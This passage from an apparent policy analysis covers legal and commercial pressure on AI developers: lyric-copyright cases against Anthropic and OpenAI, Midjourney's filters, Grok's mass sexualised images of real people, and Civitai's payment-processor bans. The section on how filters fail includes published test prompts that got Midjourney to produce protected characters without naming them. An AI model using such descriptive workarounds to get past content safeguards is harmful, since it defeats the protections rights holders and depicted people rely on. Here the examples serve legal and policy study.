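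Lee heard the arguments on 21 October 2026 and did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which Claude puts together from existing songs, might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). But at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

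Publishers have also sued Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 other songs. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* puts that claim at $3 billion, which equals the legal maximum of $150,000 per song for 20,000 songs. A judge has dismissed the claim but allowed the publishers to file a revised version, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

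### A German court finds lyrics inside the model

A Munich court took a stricter view of similar facts on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Users could get ChatGPT to reproduce them with simple requests, such as asking for a song's lyrics by title.

The court ruled that OpenAI's models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. It considered it irrelevant that a language model stores numbers rather than sentences, as long as a simple request could reproduce the lyrics. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns, known as text and data mining. The court accepted that this exception could cover the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model.

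The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because the users' requests were so simple that the model, not the user, had determined the content. Anthropic argues the opposite in California. The court did reject GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. The ruling came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal.

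The Munich ruling makes an output filter much less valuable as a legal defence. In California, a filter that blocked every protected line would remove the publishers' best evidence. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the developer could still be infringing if the lyrics remained in the model and could be extracted without the filter. It would then need a licence or a model that had not memorised the songs.

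### Midjourney's existing filters

Anthropic agreed to keep filters it already had, whereas Disney and Universal, which sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, used its existing filters to argue for more. In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), the studios point out that Midjourney already blocks some violent and nude images, and argue that it could just as well block their characters. They suggest rejecting prompts that ask for the characters and checking finished images before users receive them. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that the existing filters also cover hate speech and political propaganda, and that users who break the rules get a standard rejection message from an "AI Moderator".

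A company can be liable for its users' infringement if it profits from it and had the power to stop it. A working nudity filter is evidence of that power. The studios also asked the court to keep Midjourney from launching its video service "without appropriate copyright protection measures", MPR News reported.

In its answer that August, Midjourney (2025) admitted that it limits violence and nudity but argued that copyright is different because it "cannot know whether any particular image is infringing" unless the owner notifies it and explains how somebody is using the image. A picture of Darth Vader might be non-commercial fan art, an early sketch for a project, or social criticism. Midjourney said the studios should have used notice and takedown and identified particular images. It also pointed out that dozens of its subscribers had email addresses at the studios.

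Midjourney is right that some pictures of Darth Vader are lawful, but this doesn't show that it can't block them. Many violent and nude pictures are lawful too, and Midjourney limits those without asking what each one is for. It could treat Vader the same way if it accepted the loss of some legitimate fan art. The number of characters is a better objection. Nudity is a single category that hardly changes, while Midjourney would have to recognise thousands of characters and add more with every new film. It would also have to decide whether to do the same for small owners, who are much less likely to sue.

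Under the studios' reasoning, a developer that builds a filter against violence also creates evidence for copyright owners. Developers are unlikely to remove such filters for that reason, since a scandal over violent images would probably do more damage. The studios mentioned Midjourney's filters against violence and nudity only to show what the company could do to protect their copyrights, and did not ask for those filters to be improved.

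No court has decided whether the argument is correct. Midjourney has asked the judge to reject the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited such claims against internet providers. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the request was still pending in October. It also describes a 29 September order requiring Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train its main models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. No cease-and-desist letter has given the studios this kind of access to Midjourney's training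 data.

### How the filters go wrong

The simplest filter checks the user's request for names and titles. It takes little computing power, but it fails whenever the user describes a character without naming it, or the model produces one unprompted. The studios' complaint cites tests of Midjourney by the scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, including three prompts that a list of forbidden names would have let through. "Popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" produced the Simpsons, "animated toys" produced the cast of Toy Story, and the single word "screencap" produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from Frozen.

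A developer can also check the output, for example by comparing each answer with a database of song lyrics and blocking it if a certain number of consecutive words match. The right number is hard to choose, because a threshold of four words would block many ordinary sentences, while a threshold of thirty would let a user obtain a whole chorus two lines at a time.

The following table shows how such filters might handle a few requests. The first is from the tests on Midjourney and the others are invented:

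| Request | What the filter looks for | Result | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" | Characters' names in the request | Allowed | Lets the Simpsons through |
| A famous chorus with every fifth word changed | Eight matching words in the answer | Allowed | Lets a near-copy through |
| A poem from 1850 that a modern song quotes | Eight matching words in the answer | Blocked | Blocks a text that anyone may copy |
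| Two lines of a song for a critic's review | Eight matching words in the answer | Blocked | Probably blocks fair use |
| A drawing that mocks Disney, with Mickey Mouse as a landlord | Characters' names in the request | Blocked | May block lawful criticism |

Better software can reduce some of these mistakes. A model that judges meaning could recognise the altered chorus, and one that checks finished images could recognise the Simpsons. But the cases in the last two rows depend on how the user intends to use the result, which the software often can't detect. The law is also unsettled. Lee has suggested that mash-ups of lyrics might be fair use, while the publishers count distorted versions of their songs as infringement. Until a court decides, Anthropic's engineers have to guess which outputs infringe.

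If few users ask for protected lyrics, even a filter with a small error rate can block more harmless answers than infringing ones. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and users ask for protected lyrics in 1,000 of them. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 950 infringing answers and miss 50. It would also block about 5,000 harmless answers, so roughly five out of six blocked answers would be mistakes.

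The order gives Anthropic more reason to worry about the 50 than about the 5,000. The publishers can report every song that gets through and demand a written answer. A critic who is refused two lines for a review has no such right and may just use a search engine. Anthropic may improve its filter to refuse fewer requests like the critic's, but if the change also let noticeably more lyrics through, the publishers could tell the judge that Anthropic had broken its promise not to weaken the guardrails.

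## Sexualised images of real people: Grok and Civitai

The publishers could sue Anthropic because they own the songs, but most people whose photographs strangers turn into sexual images own no song, character or famous name, and no company loses money from the images. Such images flooded X in the winter of 2025 to 2026, when its chatbot Grok altered photographs on request. Some months earlier, card payment processors had pushed Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, into banning models of real people.

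### How many images Grok made

On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature for editing photos with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could ask Grok to undress the woman in a stranger's holiday photo, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Two days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and then owned X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Requests then surged, and Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

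For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify pictures of women and one to classify whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample was drawn from about 4.6 million images, which implies about three million sexualised images in total. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and counts any picture of someone in swimwear or underwear. The center did not assess whether the people shown had agreed, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts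 Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so some may have asked for the pictures themselves. A separate study, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

The best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is extrapolated from 101 images in the center's sample. With so few images, sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Even 19,000 would mean more than 1,500 a day.

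Some of the women were musicians, actresses or influencers, and others were ordinary users of X. Abusers also used photographs of private people from outside X. In a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, one plaintiff says the pictures of her came from her school yearbook and a homecoming event (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

### Who acted, and when

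| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X | Introduced the feature |
| By 6 January 2026 | Governments in several countries | Demanded explanations or began inquiries |
| 8 or 9 January | X | Limited image creation through Grok's X account to paying users |
| Second week of January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X | Stopped Grok's X account from putting real people in revealing clothing |
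| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies |

Governments responded within about a week. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, described objections from around the world on 6 January. The first steps included French ministers reporting X to prosecutors and India's technology ministry formally demanding that X remove obscene material, according to Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI flooding X*. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) notes that Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

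It is much harder to tell what X's commercial partners did. In their account of 22 January, Conger and colleagues describe an outcry from victims and regulators but mention no action by an advertiser, an app store or a payment firm. This is only weak evidence that none of them acted, because an advertiser can stop buying space without announcing it and an app store can privately threaten to remove an app. The evidence shows that governments acted publicly before X's first restriction, but not whether a commercial partner had already acted in private.

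Advertisers, app stores and payment firms each had some leverage over X. Advertisers could easily see the problem because Grok posted the images in public, where anyone could photograph an ad beside one. But an advertiser that left would have joined companies X was already suing over an alleged boycott. App stores could have cut X off from new users, but this would have meant a dispute with a very large customer. Payment firms became more closely involved on 8 or 9 January, when X began charging users for image creation. Futurism points out that paying users could still have Grok undress people in images.

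Stopping might also have reduced X's traffic and advertising revenue. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other events may have contributed, but a platform that sells advertising usually gains from extra traffic. The potential loss raised K, the cost of complying in the conditions set out earlier.

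The restriction of 14 January covered only Grok's account on X, where it applied to everyone, including subscribers. The account then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, although it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In Grok's own app and on its website, users could still generate sexual images in private, where neither an advertiser nor the person in the photograph was likely to see them. The change therefore did more to protect people from public humiliation than to stop strangers from making the images.

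In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images of them were still on Grok's platform. Famous women may have a right of publicity worth enforcing, but they would have to enforce it image by image or sue.

### The investigations since January

Regulators acted early but have been slow to finish. The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because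 it was either part of X or closely enough related to it, and asks whether Europe needed its new ban on nudification apps or better enforcement of existing rules.

Ofcom (2026) published an update on its own investigation in October.

Virginia and Oregon based their lawsuits on consumer protection law, so they don't need to own the images or represent someone who does. Both allege that Musk's companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon's additional argument would matter more for future products, because a company can avoid a claim about misleading promises by promising less. The courts have not yet decided either case.

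### What card processors demanded of Civitai

Payment firms are neither licensors nor advertisers, but they make a useful comparison because they can cut off a site's income and because they objected to a whole kind of content at Civitai, regardless of who appeared in it.

Civitai's users share models that generate images. Many of these are adapters, small add-on files that make a general image model reproduce a particular style, object or face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and counted 33,804 adapters that imitated real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 such models, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers analysed more than 2,000 of the models in detail, and 96% targeted women. Some of the people imitated were celebrities, but others were Instagram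 users without a significant following.

Civitai also let users offer rewards for models they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for a real person's likeness. The notice allowed only non-sexual, non-commercial images and explained how the person depicted could ask for the request's removal. As with Sora's original opt-out for characters, that person had to discover the request before objecting to it. Disney employs people to look for unwanted uses of its characters, but an Instagram user with 300 followers would probably never look for such a request.

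In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It kept content showing real people but demonetised it and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost card payments. On Monday 19 May, it told users that from that Friday they could no longer use a card to start a membership or buy "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

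The same month, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says the site cited both the payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, so the processors were only part of the reason for the ban.

A processor has this much power because it loses far less than the site does when it drops the site. Suppose, with invented figures, that an image site takes $10 million a year by card and its processor keeps 3%, or $300,000. If the processor sees a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost it $20 million, its expected loss is $1 million, which is more than it earns from the site, so it is better off leaving. The site would then lose up to $10 million in sales, so it will accept a ban on models of real people that costs it $1.5 million in sales if that keeps the processor.

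If Civitai were a hundred times bigger, the processor would earn $30 million in fees and have a strong reason to keep it as a customer. A processor that can afford to drop Civitai may therefore hesitate to drop a company the size of X, even over worse images.

Payment firms can also move faster than regulators. Ofcom can ask a court for an order that cuts off a service's British income. But in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), conceded that the court process does not allow "particularly speedy action". Civitai's users had four days' notice. But a processor, unlike a court, does not have to hear the service's side or give reasons.

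Payment processors also apply their rules inconsistently. 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* reports that Stripe dropped a gift-list site popular with sex workers, but had handled Civitai's payments despite its own rules against adult content. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* reports that similar pressure affected games on the site Itch.io. A sexual game about invented characters may offend a card company, but it doesn't humiliate a real person as a deepfake does.

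### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short grace period before it removed the banned models. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save copies. They uploaded about 5,000 models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That equals about 15% of the likeness models in the earlier survey. Hugging Face prohibits content that enables sexual exploitation or harassment, but it relies on people to report violations.

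Some users might have moved to Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai. In July 2025, however, Tensor.Art also restricted sexual content and AI models of celebrities under pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) describes. Because the same few payment firms serve most commercial sites, they can press for similar restrictions on the sites users move to, which Disney could not do with its letter to Character.AI.

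They have no such power over files people have already downloaded. An adapter keeps working on its owner's computer without a subscription, and the owner can share it for free. The bans probably still helped, because a curious beginner could no longer find thousands of faces in one searchable catalogue. But people without the skill or equipment can ask others to make the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected 80,366 posts over 41 days from a 4chan board for such requests, and describes a problem that extends far beyond celebrities.

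Seven months after Civitai's ban, users could make sexualised images of a real person with Grok from one photograph and a one-sentence prompt, without an adapter. Grok was also part of a social network with hundreds of millions of potential viewers.

Public officials have tried to use payment firms' power. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) notes that 47 attorneys general wrote to payment companies in 2025 about sexual deepfakes.

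### Reporting the same picture in two ways

In 2024, people who found a sexual image of themselves on X could ask the platform to remove it by reporting a breach of its policy against non-consensual nudity or by sending a copyright notice. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested which worked better.

The researchers used an AI model to make five pictures of nude women, and checked with facial recognition software and image searches that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts. They then posed as the women shown and reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement.

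X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the others during the three-week study. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted the copyright group's pictures, while the other five accounts received no penalty or message.

The same five pictures appeared in both groups, which rules them out as the cause of the difference. The legal consequences of ignoring a report probably explain it. X risks losing its protection from copyright damages if it ignores a valid notice, but it faced no comparable penalty for ignoring a report under its own policy. The nudity reports were also harder to judge. X permits consensual adult nudity, so a moderator had to decide whether the woman had consented, whereas a copyright notice comes with a legal statement of ownership. X evidently accepted these statements without much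 checking, since a picture made entirely by AI may have no copyright owner.

The study was small. X removed all copies of each picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals are closer to five independent decisions. All the women appeared white and young, the accounts were new, and the average post had about eight views. X might have responded differently to a picture that thousands of people had seen. The researchers also sent the copyright reports a week after the others, and had to make them longer because X had asked for more information when they tried a short version. These limitations are unlikely to fully explain why X removed all 25, but the exact rates apply only to X in 2024.

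Copyright notices are much less effective elsewhere. *A Law of One's Own* (2024), by many of the same researchers, tracked 70,502 web addresses reported for hosting intimate images without permission. Only 4% of the pages were gone within 48 hours, and more than half were still online after 60 days. Most of the notices came from performers who were protecting commercial videos and have more experience of copyright than a private person does. Many of the sites were small, and an American notice has little effect on a site based abroad.

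### Who owns the picture

Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it, and being the person in it gives no right to send a notice. These examples are invented, and the answers assume ordinary American rules:

| Picture | Who probably owns the copyright | Can the woman shown send a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A nude selfie that her former boyfriend posts | She does | Yes |
| A nude photograph that he took of her | He does | No |
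| A Grok edit of her own holiday selfie | She owns the selfie that Grok altered | Probably |
| A Grok edit of her school yearbook portrait | The photographer or the photographer's employer | Not without the owner's help |
| A new image from an adapter trained on her face | Perhaps nobody | Probably not |

In the second row, copyright favours the person who may be abusing the woman pictured. In the last row, the picture may not copy any particular photograph, and no one has copyright in their own face, so she may have no copyright claim. Disney, by contrast, can object to a new drawing of Elsa because copyright protects the character.

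Even a woman who owns the copyright in the picture has to give her name and address in the takedown notice, and the platform passes them to the person who posted it. The right of publicity doesn't depend on who took the photograph, but it has no takedown procedure.

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, whoever owns the copyright. The FTC enforces the requirement. X now has a reporting option for these requests, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Only a new test could show how quickly X acts on them. In Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026), Qiwei Li, who led the 2024 audit, says that victims still have to search for the images themselves, document and report them, and start again when the same picture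 appears on another site.

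## What public authorities can borrow and what they must supply

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives people shown in intimate images a removal procedure roughly like the one copyright owners have had since 1998, and platforms that ignore either procedure face legal risk. Congress could have left the problem to advertisers and payment firms instead. Legal scholars have long debated when a government should rely on one company to stop another's misconduct.

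### When to rely on a third party

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. An accountant, for example, can stop a client's fraud by refusing to approve false accounts. Kraakman argued that such liability makes sense under four conditions. First, penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak to deter serious misconduct. Second, the third party lacks enough reason of its own to step in, since otherwise the law adds little. Third, the third party can prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a way around it. Fourth, the law can get the third party to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

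The condition about weak penalties often does not hold for AI developers. A developer has a known address, money and control over its model, so a government can usually penalise it directly. An anonymous user who posts a deepfake is much harder to find, so there is good reason to put the duty on the platform, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does.

Licensors, advertisers and verification vendors do poorly on the other three conditions:

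| Enforcer | Its own reasons to act | Power to prevent the harm | Ability to detect the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensor | Strong if its character appears, otherwise almost none | Can stop the use of its character, but not of a nameless one | Good for public videos, poor for private chats |
| Advertiser | Strong after bad publicity, otherwise weak | Low if other bidders take the space | Poor without a vendor or a journalist |
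| Verification vendor | Depends on what its clients will pay for | Can keep an ad off a page, but not remove the page | Fair for web pages, poor for private chats |

The main problem is that rights holders have limited power to prevent the harm. A law that fined Disney for harm done by an unlicensed Rey chatbot would punish the company whose character somebody had copied, and developers could still offer the same chatbot without the name. Fining a licensor over a chatbot it had licensed would be more reasonable, because it could have set conditions and earned money from the product. Payment processors come closer to Kraakman's description, since a commercial site can hardly operate without them.

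More recent research treats regulation as a relationship between three parties. *Introducing regulatory intermediaries*, by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, describes a regulator, the companies it regulates, and an intermediary that uses its own abilities and authority to help either of them. A safety inspector who checks factories against a government standard is one such intermediary. Most of the private enforcers described so far acted without a regulator. Disney decided for itself what Character.AI should delete, and GARM's members wrote their own definition of unsafe content.

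*Enriching the RIT framework*, by the same three scholars, stresses that intermediaries pursue their own goals and that it matters who selects them. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira found a related problem among the outside firms that companies hire to check their legal compliance. Expectations of these firms are high, but they rarely face lawsuits when they fail, and the executives who hire them do not necessarily want them to be strict. A marketing director who has promised the board a safe campaign may not want a strict verification vendor either.

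Regulators can also order one company to police another. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that make large firms reserve the right to inspect their business partners and punish violations. Under a similar rule, any company that licenses a children's character to an AI developer would have to test the product on accounts registered to children and report serious failures to a regulator. Van Loo considers such arrangements promising for regulators with few resources but warns that bad design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The testing rule would also apply only to products that use licensed characters.

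### Opening private checks to outsiders

Governments could benefit more from private enforcement, without giving anyone new powers, by making its terms and results public. The laws and bills discussed below do not require this disclosure.

Public authorities could start with licences. Disney and OpenAI, for example, never published their appendix of unacceptable uses. American securities law makes public companies file contracts that are important to investors, but a clause about how a character may be used is unlikely to qualify. A new rule could require companies to publish only the safety terms, including whether each one applies to the whole service or just to the licensor's characters, while leaving prices and plots confidential. Companies might respond by writing vaguer terms, but a regulator could reduce that risk by reading the full contract and publishing a summary.

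A government could replace voluntary audits of verification vendors with compulsory ones. The auditor would test every vendor on the same pages, which people had already classified, and publish the share of hateful pages each vendor missed and the share of ordinary news articles it blocked. Suppose the test contains 1,000 hateful pages and 9,000 news articles. One vendor catches 900 of the hateful pages but also blocks 900 articles, while another catches 800 and blocks 90. An advertiser could reasonably prefer either vendor. If the auditor published only the share of hateful pages missed, vendors could improve their results by blocking more news.

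The US Securities and Exchange Commission must examine each registered credit rating agency every year, a model that other public authorities could follow. But regulators had also written the agencies' ratings into their own rules, which made the agencies very hard to replace even after they misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010, Congress told regulators to remove the ratings from their rules. A government that required advertisers to use DoubleVerify's scores could repeat this mistake. It could also be tempted to decide which opinions count as unsafe, and the FTC's orders on advertising agencies make that risk plausible.

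Researchers need the underlying data as well as published averages. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms to study the risks those platforms create. Verification vendors are not such platforms, so researchers such as Adalytics have no similar right to their data and risk a lawsuit. A law could give approved researchers access to page-level scores and protect them from lawsuits over how they obtained the data, while leaving them liable for false claims.

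Vendors could also report what they find to a regulator. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) examines a proposal to have gatekeepers report suspected wrongdoing by their clients, as banks do with suspected money laundering, without having to stop it themselves. This would suit vendors, which are better at finding a problem page than at removing it. American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but it may not cover a firm that only scores other people's pages. Licensors could similarly send a regulator a copy of any letter that describes danger to children. The main drawback is the volume of reports. Banks file millions a year, partly because they can be penalized for missing a report but usually not for filing an unnecessary one.

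### Rights in faces and voices

Governments can also give more people intellectual property rights like those that make platforms respond to Disney. In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove AI deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

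Classifying the right as federal intellectual property should also bring it within Section 230's intellectual property exception, which may not cover state publicity rights. If somebody used Grok to alter a woman's school yearbook portrait, she could object in her own name without finding the photographer. The right would not help against a racist video of an invented person or a nameless chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

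Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that some senators also had First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before a full vote.

Censorship is a serious worry because platforms lose so little by removing a video. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly keeping an illegal deepfake costs a platform $10,000 on average, while removing any video costs it $2 in lost advertising. The platform then saves money by removing a video whenever the complaint has more than a 0.02% chance of being valid. A politician could therefore get a genuine recording removed by calling it a deepfake. X's loose checking of copyright claims in the 2024 audit suggests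 that platforms would not always catch such false complaints.

Denmark has chosen a similar approach. On 8 October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent. She hoped it would take effect at the new year (B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026)). Earlier drafts had start dates of 31 March and 1 July 2026. The bill covers everyone's appearance and voice, and gives artists extra protection against imitations of their performances.

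The Danish government put these protections in copyright law, although most people who need them are not artists. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the draft would give people a legal basis for removal notices under the Digital Services Act. The Act sets out how platforms must handle notices about illegal content, but other laws largely define what is illegal. Under the draft, a Danish teacher could cite a specific law when reporting a fake video of herself.

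Critics doubt that protection for a person's voice and image belongs in copyright law. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) notes that European law has traditionally protected both through personality rights, which the person cannot transfer. In a question published by Folketinget (2025), the Danish parliament, a member cited similar criticism from the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz and asked why a law meant to stop sharing belonged in a system built to encourage it through licences. The danger is that a young actor signs away the rights to a digital copy of their face in a contract they can't afford to refuse.

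The bill allows satire and political criticism unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Another parliamentary question published by Folketinget cites a concern from Justitia, a Danish think tank, that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation. Stampe has conceded that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

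Enforcement would also depend heavily on the victim. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* points out that breaking the new rules was not a crime under the draft, so the injured person had to sue. The Danish Ministry of Culture acknowledged in 2025 that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a video could remain visible abroad. The ministry expected supervisors to fine platforms that failed to meet their duties under the Digital Services Act.

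### Laws that protect people directly

Three recent laws do not require the victim to own anything:

| Law | Main duty | Who enforces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duty since 19 May 2026 | Platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | The FTC | Private image-making, and humiliating fakes that are not intimate |
| California's companion chatbot law, since 1 January 2026 | Chatbot operators must disclose that users are talking to AI, and take precautions over suicide and minors | Injured users, by suing | Most other dangerous advice |
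| EU ban on nudification apps, since 2 December 2026 | Companies may not supply AI tools for making sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | National authorities and, for some systems, the European Commission | Removing existing images, and tools people have already downloaded |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A platform that receives a valid removal request must take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Victims cannot sue under the Act if a platform does nothing, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it. Unlike the copyright procedure, the Act does not require platforms to let the person who posted an image object to its removal, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Platforms therefore risk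 a penalty for acting too slowly but almost nothing for removing too much.

The law California passed in October 2025 comes closest to covering the conversations that private enforcers miss. Operators must follow a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user every three hours to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. An injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

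Such a law can miss much of what the tests on Character.AI found. The "therapist" that insisted it was a real person would probably break the disclosure rule if nothing else made it clear to the child that it was AI. But the "art teacher" could confess romantic feelings to a child without saying anything sexually explicit. Rey's advice about antidepressants might also fall outside the law, unless the conversation turned to suicide or self-harm. The law exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health, so a talking Darth Vader would be exempt only if the developer had restricted him in this way.

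The EU ban applies before anyone has published a picture. The European Parliament backed it in June 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act, according to Kammer's *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026). Fines for banned practices under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. An app that advertises undressing people is an easy case, but a general image tool such as Grok is harder because its developer can say it had safeguards, and regulators will have to decide whether they were good enough. The AI Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity, so authorities would have to use national criminal law against a teenager who makes such an image at home.

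None of these laws settles who may buy a failed chatbot company's conversations. In Character.AI's case, state attorneys general had to take that question to the bankruptcy court.

### When officials use private power against speech

Officials who cannot ban an opinion may be tempted to ask a company to punish it. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, then New York's top financial regulator, of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. It held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to cut ties with it, but may not threaten companies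 with enforcement to punish or suppress the group's speech.

The distinction matters for anyone who wants to use payment firms or advertisers as regulators. When 47 attorneys general wrote to payment companies about sexual deepfakes, they were mostly targeting content that the law can restrict. If one of them had privately offered to drop an investigation in return for cutting off a newspaper, the case would look much more like Vullo's. Public requests that name the unlawful content and make no threats are safer, though a company that depends on a regulator may still take them as threats. Victims of such pressure may also struggle to get compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

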